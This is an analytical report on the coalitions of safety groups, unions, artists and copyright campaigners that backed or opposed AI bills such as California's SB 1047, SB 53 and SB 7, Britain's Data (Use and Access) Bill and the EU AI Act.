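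The cuts also removed provisions that the bill's allies had wanted. Economic Security California Action, the third sponsor, had defended the pricing rules as a response to Amazon, Google and Microsoft's control over cloud computing and large models. The Latino Community Foundation had backed the bill largely for the same rules and for CalCompute, which it hoped would give small businesses and non-profits access to AI. Both kept supporting the bill after it lost the pricing rules and most of CalCompute. This is better evidence of commitment than their original endorsements, because by then the bill offered them much less of what they had asked for.

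### The sponsors and their recruits

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes it, helps to draft it and leads the lobbying. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Encode Justice brought its network of young activists. Economic Security California Action belongs to the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

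The bill's supporters made different cases for it. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety spoke of reducing the risk of critical harm as models grew more powerful. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said it was "long past due" to hold Big Tech accountable for its influence and power, an argument a union official could agree with without having thought about rogue AI.

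In April, the bill's supporters were mostly safety groups, research organisations and small technology companies. The coalition was much more varied by September, when Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide whether to sign the bill. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times, in a story reprinted as GovTech's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill*, that the outcome of such a bill could depend on "who the last person on the call was". This gave the sponsors a reason to seek supporters who had access to him.

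The campaign page *Help spread the word!* asked online creators to record short videos for Newsom and offered them talking points, a draft script and feedback on their videos. ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than three million families, wrote to the governor that parents were always "playing catch up" with new threats to their children and now had a rare chance to act first. Accountable Tech, a group critical of large technology companies, collected more than 7,000 petition signatures. The Verge and Variety reported on SAG-AFTRA's part in the campaign but did not explain who first approached the union.

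### When each ally joined

An endorsement in April could influence the wording of the bill, but by September only Newsom's decision to sign or veto it remained.

| Organisation | Earliest date of known support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| District Council of Iron Workers, California | By 2 April | Senate committee's list |
| SEIU California (service workers) | By 2 July | Assembly committee's list |
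| SAG-AFTRA | 9 September | Letter to Newsom |
| National Organization for Women (NOW) | By 11 September | Letter to Newsom |
| Hollywood artists | 24 September | Open letter to Newsom |
| United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) | By 29 September | Sponsors' list |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | By 29 September | Sponsors' list |

The evidence is weakest for UFCW and the state federation. It comes from the sponsors' joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which gives no dates and counts "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition. Neither organisation appears on the Senate's list of supporters of 28 August, but that list is also flawed. It omits SEIU California, which was on the Assembly's list in July, and records the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as both a supporter and an opponent. UFCW and the state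 federation may therefore have joined before September. Nothing in the release suggests that they did more than endorse the bill.

The Iron Workers and SEIU California backed the bill early enough to affect its drafting, but their reasons are hard to establish. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes the Latino Community Foundation at length but does not quote either union. The Iron Workers' support is more surprising than SEIU's, because construction workers stand to gain from building data centres.

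### What the letters argued

The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (11 September 2024) published the letters from SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women. SAG-AFTRA told Newsom that people had already used AI to make fake pornographic images of performers and to steal their likenesses, and that SB 1047 was "a measured first step" towards protecting the union's members and the public.

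This was a weak argument for the bill, which would not have stopped anyone from making such images. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, made a better one to Variety. He said performers had experienced the dangers of one kind of AI first-hand, and that the bill applied only to very powerful and expensive systems that could do damage on a mass scale. "Why not regulate at that level?" he asked. His argument explains why the union saw no harm in the bill, but explains less well why a performers' union should spend effort on it.

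Christian Nunes, NOW's president, wrote that the dangers experts warned of "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". She told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold technology companies accountable. Fund Her came closest to the safety groups' view, warning that it would be too late to add safeguards once somebody had built an "independent thinking AI". Its founder said that society had been too slow to restrain social media and should not repeat the mistake.

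The artists' letter followed on 24 September. Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and J.J. Abrams were among the signatories. A person in touch with the group told The Verge that one of the signatories had written it. They reminded Newsom that they had voted for him and thanked him for the digital-replica laws he had signed the week before. They wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about "protecting everyone".

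Some of the bill's celebrity supporters dismissed the safety groups' ideas. The comedian Adam Conover said in a video that much of what people heard about "the robot uprising is fluff and BS and marketing". He still backed the bill because he thought the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks and doing too little about them. The clean-food campaign had also worked even though its supporters had mixed motives.

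### SAG-AFTRA's work for its own bills

SAG-AFTRA had two other AI bills before the legislature that summer. AB 2602 concerned contracts that let an employer use a digital replica in place of a performer. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* explains that the bill ruled out this use if the replica did work the performer could have done in person, the contract did not specify how the employer would use the replica, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. The bill therefore gave unrepresented performers some of the protection that union members had won in the 2023 strike. AB 1836 required the consent of a dead performer's estate before anyone used a replica of the performer's voice or likeness, and removed earlier exemptions for film and television.

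The union put far more into these two bills than into SB 1047.

| Stage | AB 2602 and AB 1836 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Helped to draft AB 2602 | No reported role |
| In the legislature | Lobbied for both as a priority; a vice-president testified for AB 1836 | Stayed out of the debate |
| On the governor's desk | Secretary-treasurer lobbied his office | Letter, public appeal, leaders' signatures on the artists' letter |
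| Result | Signed 17 September | Vetoed 29 September |

The Verge's second report, *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, noted that it was unclear at first how hard SAG-AFTRA would push for SB 1047. The union listed 18 other state and federal AI bills on its website that year, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. According to Variety, it took no part in the debate over SB 1047 while the bill was in the legislature. SAG-AFTRA, the biggest name in the later labour coalition, had still not taken a position when the Assembly removed the Labor Commissioner's power to sue in August.

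The union's main contribution in September was to use some of its goodwill with the governor. Crabtree-Ireland signed the artists' letter, as did the union's president, Fran Drescher, its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, and 12 members of its national board. Sean Astin, a board member, also sent Newsom a long letter. Several other signatories had helped Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. A politician with national ambitions might not want to disappoint such people, but they could ask him for only so many favours. Nobody has reported that the union gave money or staff to the campaign for the bill.

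There is no sign that the safety groups returned the help. When SAG-AFTRA's two replica bills became law, the union thanked its own officers, the legislature and Newsom, but none of SB 1047's sponsors. The sponsors did not mention the replica bills in their statement on the veto. SAG-AFTRA may not have needed their help, since the state Senate had passed AB 2602 37 to 1. Even so, an endorsement would have taken the safety groups little effort and shown that they took performers' concerns seriously for their own sake. The only trace of joint work in the sponsors' release is a list of people available for interview, which included four of the union's leaders, whom journalists had to book through the Center for AI Safety.

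### Whether the union had taken a separate deal

Newsom signed AB 2602 and AB 1836, the digital-replica bills, at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles, with Drescher, Fisher and Crabtree-Ireland beside him. Less than two weeks later, he vetoed SB 1047, the bill the safety groups cared about most. The result looks like a separate deal with the actors' union. Before the veto, a person in touch with SB 1047's celebrity supporters told The Verge that a number of them felt "Newsom has played them", and that he had signed the replica bills with great ceremony to make people think he had dealt with the whole subject. Others still trusted him to sign SB 1047.

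SAG-AFTRA does not seem to have agreed to such an exchange, because it kept supporting the bill after 17 September. Its three most senior leaders signed the artists' letter a week later. The signatories thanked Newsom for the replica laws but told him they were not enough. Jason George, an actor on the union's board who had helped to negotiate the 2023 contract, told The Verge that he was "a huge Gavin Newsom fan", was grateful for the two laws and wanted SB 1047 as well.

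The union's letter to Newsom of 9 September also suggests that it did not intend to trade its silence on SB 1047. All three bills were then on his desk, and a cautious lobbyist might have waited until the two replica bills, which mattered most to the union, were safe. The risk was probably small, because the replica bills had little opposition and Newsom had not yet publicly expressed doubts about SB 1047.

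The second reading therefore fits the evidence much better: SAG-AFTRA kept supporting SB 1047 after it had won its own bills. Newsom may well have hoped that the signing ceremony would reduce anger over a veto. If so, the ceremony was a concession by the governor but not a bargain with the union. The alliance survived, though the union gave up nothing by staying, since Newsom could not take back a law he had signed.

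Other parts of the creative sector did not join the alliance. Variety reported that no other Hollywood union became involved in SB 1047. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists who design the look of films and video games, is not on the Senate's list of the bill's supporters. It concentrated on AB 2013, a bill that made developers disclose whether they trained their models on copyrighted work. Newsom signed that bill too, and the association's policy advocate described the new law as "very general, but it's a start".

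### The opponents' case and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote against the bill, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned hard to stop it. Several prominent Democrats also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, then the mayor of San Francisco. The bill's supporters were just as mixed, and included Elon Musk, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the National Organization for Women (NOW).

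Many opponents doubted that the danger was real. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, a director of Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained of laws based on "science fiction fantasies" and wanted legislators to pursue people who were already misusing AI. Gebru and her colleagues had objected to the pause letter in similar terms in 2023, although they wanted stricter regulation of the companies and Chamber of Progress wanted less. Supporters replied with the letter from employees of leading AI companies, which came out on 9 September, the day SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom. The employees wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", as quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They knew the technology well, and some had reason to fear for their careers, so their letter was harder to dismiss than one from actors.

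Business groups argued that the bill punished the wrong people. Y Combinator said that responsibility for misuse should rest with whoever abuses a model, and that the threshold of 10^26 operations was arbitrary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association writing for a group of business organisations, said it might support a California bill the next year if it built on federal safety standards. That offer suited companies that wanted no law in 2024. But the complaint about the threshold was fair, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

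The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development, feared that the bill would discourage open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and alter. Y Combinator went further and called the shutdown rule a possible "backdoor" ban on open-source AI. The final text did not support that claim, because a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. However, the duty to take reasonable care also covered altered copies, up to a limit on further training. Before publishing a model, a company would have had to consider how others might alter it, because it could not later add safeguards to copies on other people's machines.

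Some companies also warned that they might leave California. Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to any covered developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the threats "just theater".

Newsom had hinted at his decision in mid-September, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He said he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI, worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source work, and distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. In his veto message, he instead argued that the bill could give people "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards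 to even the basic functions of a large model. He said any law should be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point, because a governor worried about small models could have asked for a wider bill, and before the veto Newsom had spoken publicly about protecting the industry. But many unionists could have shared Newsom's objection about how AI is used. A rule for AI in critical decisions might cover software that ranks job applicants or overrides a nurse, and SB 1047 covered neither. Newsom could therefore have divided the coalition by also offering to regulate AI at work. Instead, he offered to convene experts on safety rules and promised to work with the legislature the following year.

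The three sponsors said they would continue. Wiener credited the campaign with helping people "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists" speak out about AI. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. In 2025 he introduced SB 53, a narrower bill on frontier models, which gave the unions their first chance to renew the alliance.

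## Copyright campaigns in Britain, the European Union and the United States from 2023

The Concept Art Association took no part in the dispute over SB 1047, but it already belonged to the Human Artistry Campaign, a much larger alliance concerned with the works that companies use to train AI. More than 40 organisations launched the campaign on 16 March 2023 at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Human Artistry Campaign*, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and the National Music Publishers' Association formed it. Similar coalitions followed in Britain and the European Union. These coalitions want AI developers to ask permission before training on copyrighted works, pay for them and disclose which ones they used.

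AI-safety groups and copyright campaigners wanted rules for the same developers, but they mostly lobbied the same officials without coordinating. Their one clear joint campaign concerned deepfakes (AI-made fakes of real people), not training data.

### Why unions and employers campaign together

RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023) lists the AFL-CIO, SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and the players' unions of three American sports leagues among the campaign's members. Other members represented record companies, music and book publishers, and newspapers. The members agreed on seven principles. Under these principles, developers should obtain a licence from the copyright owner for everything they train on and for everything used to build any existing model they adopt. They should also keep complete records of the works, performances and likenesses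 they use. Governments should create no new copyright exemptions for AI.

Record labels and singers both gain from a rule that companies need a licence to train on a song, because rights owners can charge for permission only if they can refuse it. However, the seven principles did not cover how owners should share the money with the people who made the work. Scriptwriters, for example, have usually handed their copyright to a studio, and the 2026 Hollywood contracts guarantee no payment for training. The unions in the alliance could therefore win the rule on permission and still receive little of the income.

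SAG-AFTRA joined the campaign four months before it went on strike against the studios. The Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for the studios, was not a founding member, although it later supported the union's position on digital replicas.

Artists hold more varied views than these coalitions do. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* draws on a survey of 252 working artists in the United States, mostly visual artists such as painters and photographers. About 22 per cent agreed that AI was both a threat to art workers and a positive development. Only 18 people shared the most common combination of answers. They considered AI both a threat and useful, and thought that developers should disclose their training data and that the artist should own the result, but they would still donate their work for training. A campaign for compulsory licences therefore does not represent their views on payment.

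Britain's Creative Rights in AI Coalition launched in December 2024 with 38 groups, including unions, authors and publishers, according to PPL's *Creative Rights in AI Coalition calls on government to protect copyright*. SiliconANGLE (2024) named the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph*, Getty Images and the Motion Picture Association among them. A year later, the coalition's *Written evidence (AIC0001)* to a House of Lords committee reported more than 70 members, some of them AI businesses. AI businesses can belong because the coalition wants a licensing market, which it says would help the AI industry grow.

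### The fight over Britain's Data (Use and Access) Bill

The British coalition formed to stop a government proposal to let AI developers copy works for data mining unless the owner opted out. This was the government's preferred option, combined with some transparency about training data, in a consultation it opened on 17 December 2024. The other options were to leave copyright law alone, require a licence in all cases, or let developers copy works freely for data mining. The coalition argued that developers should have to seek permission, so that illustrators and songwriters would not have to find out who was copying their work and object.

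More than 1,000 musicians put their names to *Is This What We Want?*, a silent protest album that the composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex released in February 2025. The Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft* credits the album and a similar campaign that used empty books for the government's later retreat. The Alliance campaigns for copyright owners, so it had a reason to judge such protests favourably.

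In Parliament, the dispute centred on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments that would have made AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. The Lords voted for versions of her proposal several times in the first half of 2025. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed them each time, and in June the Lords gave way. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, more than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed a letter to the prime minister in May that Kidron had coordinated.

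Kidron did not win a disclosure requirement, but the final Act required the government to assess the economic effects of its options and report to Parliament. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, the UK Government dropped the opt-out as its preferred option. Most of the 11,520 responses to the consultation had rejected it. Many repeated or adapted template letters, so the total is better evidence of how well the creative sector had organised than of 11,520 separate opinions. The proposal also had little support on the AI side, where some companies and researchers complained that it would be more restrictive than the law in competing countries.

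The government may have begun to retreat much earlier. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* notes that sources close to Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, were already describing the opt-out as one of several possibilities in May 2025, the month of the artists' letter and some of Kidron's victories in the Lords.

The campaign had blocked one change in the law but had not obtained the one it wanted. Ministers said they would not reform copyright until they were confident of the results, would not intervene in the licensing market for now, and would work with industry on "best practice" for disclosing training data. Equity, the British performers' union, still welcomed the decision, saying in The Canary's *Equity welcomes government backpedalling on AI training* (2026) that the original plan would have been "an act of national self-sabotage".

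Progress since then has been slow. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty to disclose training data, passed 10,000 signatures. The government replied in August 2026 that it was reviewing best practice. In October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, complained that it was unclear which minister was in charge of the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the government would open a consultation on digital replicas that it had scheduled for the summer.

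### ControlAI, PauseAI and the British creative sector

Equity looked for help mainly within the labour movement. Its general secretary, Paul Fleming, appealed to other unions in *This isn't innovation, it's exploitation*. The Morning Star reported that Equity's conference had asked the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, to lobby for a legal right to one's own voice and image. In its AI manifesto for creative workers, the TUC called for stronger copyright rules and a taskforce of creative workers, unions and technologists.

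ControlAI came closer than any other British safety group to a partnership with the creative sector. It campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but in December 2023 it began a campaign to ban deepfakes. It drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and 64 British legislators endorsed its policy. ControlAI says in *Campaign against Deepfakes* that it "spearheaded" an international coalition whose members came mostly from outside the field of AI risk. Cumming (2024), in *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign*, lists the Future of Life Institute, SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Equality Now and Plan International among the members. The singer Annie Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance, a musicians' group that also belonged to the Human Artistry Campaign, joined in August 2024.

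The coalition wanted to make everyone in the "supply chain" of a deepfake liable, from the person who posts it to the company whose model produced it. This would give performers a defendant who could pay damages, and would give safety groups the principle that a developer is responsible for what other people do with its model, which was also the most disputed idea in SB 1047. The two sides may have agreed so easily because neither had to give anything up.

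ControlAI contributed much more than a signature, drafting bills and working with legislators. The unions' contribution is harder to measure. SAG-AFTRA signed the campaign's open letter and invited readers of its magazine to do the same (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). But SAG-AFTRA and NOW were campaigning beside a safety group at least a month before they wrote to Newsom about SB 1047. That contact may help explain why a performers' union supported a bill about weapons and cyberattacks, although the Future of Life Institute was not one of the bill's sponsors.

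The partnership did not cover training data. ControlAI started a separate campaign on superintelligence in June 2024, six months before the British government published its opt-out proposal.

PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, has attracted artists without forming an alliance with their organisations. In February 2026 its British branch marched past technology companies' offices in London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms. One of Pull the Plug's founders, Harry Atkinson, had been a story editor in the film industry. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* put the crowd at about 300. The marchers included three authors and illustrators of picture books, one of whom had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". The three came as individuals, and the supporting organisation the organisers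 mentioned to Transformer was an environmental group.

*One year of PauseAI UK*, the branch's review of its work to the spring of 2026, covers two conferences, a debate in Parliament and a letter signed by 63 politicians. It describes the march as a success for coalition-building but mentions no union or creative body as a partner. PauseAI UK was looking for donors at the time, so it would have had good reason to mention Equity or the Society of Authors if either had worked with it.

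### The AI Act and its code of practice

In the European Union, the two camps asked for nearly the same thing. In late 2023, while the European Parliament and the member states were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed exempting foundation models and relying on self-regulation instead. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Under the proposal, many of the costs and liabilities would have fallen on the smaller businesses that used the models.

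Safety groups opposed the exemption. In its newsletter that November, *Save the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute blamed lobbying by American, French and German AI companies and pointed to support from an association of 45,000 small technology businesses. It also publicised a poll that ControlAI had commissioned from YouGov. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, it argued that controls have to begin "upstream", with the developer, because voluntary codes are a weak substitute for law. Euronews (2023) reported a letter dated 26 November from another group of experts to the leaders of the three countries.

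Three days before that letter, some fifteen organisations of journalists, translators, screenwriters, songwriters and other creators issued their own statement, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency* reported. They wanted developers to keep records of the copyrighted works they trained on and to prove that the training was lawful. In CIAM's *Europe's creative community urges EU policymakers to put transparency back*, they also said they were "deeply alarmed" by attempts to replace real obligations on foundation models with "light touch self-regulation". In CMU's *Creator groups call for EU AI Act to retain strong transparency obligations* (2023), the head of the independent record labels' association asked for the same record-keeping, which she thought essential for negotiating licences.

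The creative sector came to this demand independently of the safety groups. In April 2023, months before the exemption became an issue, European authors and performers had asked for rules on generative AI "across the entire product cycle", particularly for foundation models (*Authors and performers call for safeguards around generative AI* (2023)). Both camps focused on the same companies, creators because they needed to know what a model had been trained on and safety groups because they were worried about what it might do.

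The exemption failed, and ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat among the group's achievements. When the Parliament approved the Act the following March, SAA's *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024) thanked MEPs for their support. Two sets of campaigners and most member states were on the same side, so nobody can say how much either campaign contributed.

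The EU AI Act deals with copyright and large-scale risks in separate provisions. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, currently those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also manage large-scale risks. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047.

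A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. The European Commission publishes the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, as separate documents. More than a thousand companies, academics and civil-society groups took part in the consultation.

| | Creative sector | Safety specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Main interest in the code | Copyright chapter, and the template for summaries of training data | Safety and security chapter |
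| Verdict | "A missed opportunity" | A marked advance on earlier practice |
| Next demand | Revisit the whole package and enforce Article 53 | Build on the chapter as a model for managing risk |

In March, journalists, publishers and film and music companies had warned the Commission that the latest draft would not make AI companies obey either the Act or copyright law, as Fortune (2025) reported. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), 40 organisations called the final version a betrayal of the Act's objectives. The signatories included the international federations of actors, musicians and journalists, and UNI MEI, which unites more than 140 entertainment unions and guilds. The federations of film producers, publishers and record companies with whom those unions negotiate over pay also signed.

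They objected that the summary template does not require developers to list individual works. Developers only have to name the main datasets they used and describe in general terms what they collected from the web. Britain's Creative Rights in AI Coalition pointed out that a novelist reading such a summary cannot tell whether her book was in the data, and so cannot easily ask for a licence or sue.

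Safety specialists were much happier with the code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praised the safety chapter in particular. Siméon Campos, who runs the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said the code had "largely improved upon" his group's framework (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). Safety specialists were partly praising their own camp's work, since Yoshua Bengio, a leading signatory of the pause letter, was one of the chapter's three chairs.

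The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different chapters. But this division made it easy for the Commission to satisfy one camp and disappoint the other. The outcome resembles a separate deal, although the two camps had no alliance to break. If they had been partners, safety groups might have pressed for better training-data summaries in 2025, or musicians' unions might have defended the safety chapter. The 40 organisations did not ask for the safety provisions to be strengthened or weakened.

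### Three American bills

American campaigners have pursued disclosure and control over likenesses through separate bills.

| Bill | Main provision | Supporters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013, California | Developers publish a summary of their training data | SAG-AFTRA, Authors Guild, National Music Publishers' Association, Transparency Coalition | Signed in September 2024; took effect on 1 January 2026 |
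| AB 412, California | Copyright owners can ask a developer about the use of their works, and sue if it does not answer | SAG-AFTRA, Concept Art Association, National Association of Voice Actors | Passed its first Assembly committee, with amendments, in March 2025 |
| NO FAKES Act, Congress | A federal right to control one's own voice and likeness | SAG-AFTRA, Disney, Motion Picture Association, OpenAI | Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in June 2026 |

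AB 2013 requires what its supporters called a high-level summary of training datasets, covering their sources or owners, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information. The supporters sent a letter to Newsom on 24 September 2024, the day of the Hollywood artists' letter on SB 1047. The Transparency Coalition (2024), which campaigns for openness about training data, published the supporters' letter. The union was therefore backing a disclosure bill and a catastrophic-risk bill at the same time, with different partners. None of SB 1047's three sponsors was among the organisations the Transparency Coalition named.

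Such a summary has the same weakness as the European template, and AB 412 was meant to fix it. The bill, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan presented on 18 March 2025, would require developers to answer when copyright owners asked about the use of a particular work. SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, which gave the union a leading role it had never had on SB 1047. The union's secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, spoke at the launch and testified before the committee later that day.

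The NO FAKES Act has the widest support of the three, probably because it does not regulate AI training. Two Democratic and two Republican senators sponsor it, according to SAG-AFTRA, which had also backed Tennessee's law on voice and likeness. Technology Magazine's *Entertainment Industry Rallies to Ban Harmful AI Deepfakes* reported that the Motion Picture Association, hesitant at first, had joined Disney and the union in supporting the bill by the time senators introduced it. Even OpenAI supports it. An AI company can accept a rule against copying a performer's face much more easily than a rule that would make it pay for every film it has trained on.

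More than 16,000 people had signed SAG-AFTRA's open letter supporting the anti-deepfake bill by the week of the June 2026 hearing, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*. The main objection on record comes from Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for free expression online. Freiberger explains in *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes* that the group fears the current draft would suppress satire and other protected speech.

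### Whether copyright claims help with safety

Some people see these causes as one struggle. At the London march, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people worried about safety, labour, democracy and art had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Copyright might slow AI development because frontier models need billions of pieces of training material. A developer that had to find and pay the owner of each one would train more slowly and at greater cost.

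The UK Government notes that companies often train their models where copyright law is most flexible, and names the United States, the EU and Japan as places where training without a licence is lawful or arguably so. A strict British law might therefore move training abroad without delaying it. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition proposes that any model on sale in Britain must have been trained in line with British copyright law, wherever the training took place. That would make the law harder to avoid, but a developer could still give up the British market and continue training elsewhere.

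The leading copyright campaigners do not want to stop AI either. The Human Artistry Campaign welcomes the technology as a tool in its first principle, and the British coalition argues that licensing will give AI companies a steady supply of good material. Large developers can afford to pay. The coalition cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, worth at least $3,000 a title, as a sign that rights-holders are winning in court. The settlement is weaker evidence than the coalition suggests, because the claims concerned pirated books and it did not decide whether training on lawfully acquired books is legal. It also did not stop Anthropic from building more powerful models.

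Licensing could even turn allies into opponents, because a publisher that earns a yearly fee from an AI company could lose that income if governments pause AI development. An illustrator who fears she will never be commissioned again does not have that conflict, and a licence fee would not solve her problem. Safety groups looking for lasting partners would therefore probably do better with performers' unions and working artists than with the companies that own the rights, even though the companies have more money and better access to ministers.

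The case for disclosure is stronger. Safety testers have good reason to want to know what is in a model's training data, such as dangerous biological information or the answers to their tests. Musicians want to know whether it includes their songs. One set of records could serve both groups, but a list designed for royalty claims would organise the data by owner, and testers would need it organised by content. California's summaries and the EU's lack the detail musicians need, and they were not written for testers.

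PauseAI UK gives the best reasons for a safety group not to campaign on copyright. It runs on about £100,000 a year, concentrates on human-level and superhuman AI, which it thinks pose the worst dangers, and is wary of diluting its message for short-term gains. But it also regards worries about jobs as important in themselves and as a "stepping stone" towards concern about extinction, which is a reason to meet artists even if it does not campaign for their royalties.

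In Britain, the two sides might find common ground in an AI bill. In its evidence to the Lords, the Creative Rights in AI Coalition said that transparency about training data also matters for "AI safety testing", and suggested that the government consider it in a future AI bill. PauseAI UK also wants an AI bill, and in 2026 it was building a coalition for a law that would make developers liable for the harm their systems cause.

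## State bills and the campaign over OpenAI's structure in 2025

In September 2025 the California legislature sent Governor Newsom two AI bills. Safety groups had proposed SB 53, which required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The state's labour federation had proposed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire a worker. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later, then signed a narrower version of the labour bill in 2026. The labour federation had backed both 2025 bills, but no AI-safety group appears among SB 7's supporters. In a separate campaign that year, safety groups, charities and some labour organisations fought OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control of the company.

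### What SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, developers judge for themselves whether the risk is unreasonable, but they have to explain publicly how they decide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach".

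The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally.

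"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company subject to it.

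Unions gained a little from the bill. It protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a serious danger. It also gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on a body that would plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster, if the legislature funds it. Neither provision affects how an ordinary employer uses AI.

Amendments in early September weakened the bill further. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million, and took whistleblower protection away from contractors. Encode, one of the sponsors, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. KQED reported that Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, the first large AI company to do so. In its letter, Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive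 technical mandates" of the year before.

Business groups still complained that the revenue threshold would exempt small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom had made much the same objection to SB 1047, but he signed a bill with an additional exemption for smaller companies. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praised the bill's "commonsense guardrails" and said it would also encourage innovation.

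### Why Newsom vetoed SB 7

SB 7 concerned automated decision systems, software that scores, ranks or recommends people to guide or replace a manager's judgment. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7*. It would have required employers to tell workers at least 30 days before starting to use such a system to make decisions about them. If an employer relied mainly on the software to discipline or dismiss a worker, a person would have had to review the result along with other relevant evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation. The worker could then have asked for the data behind the decision.

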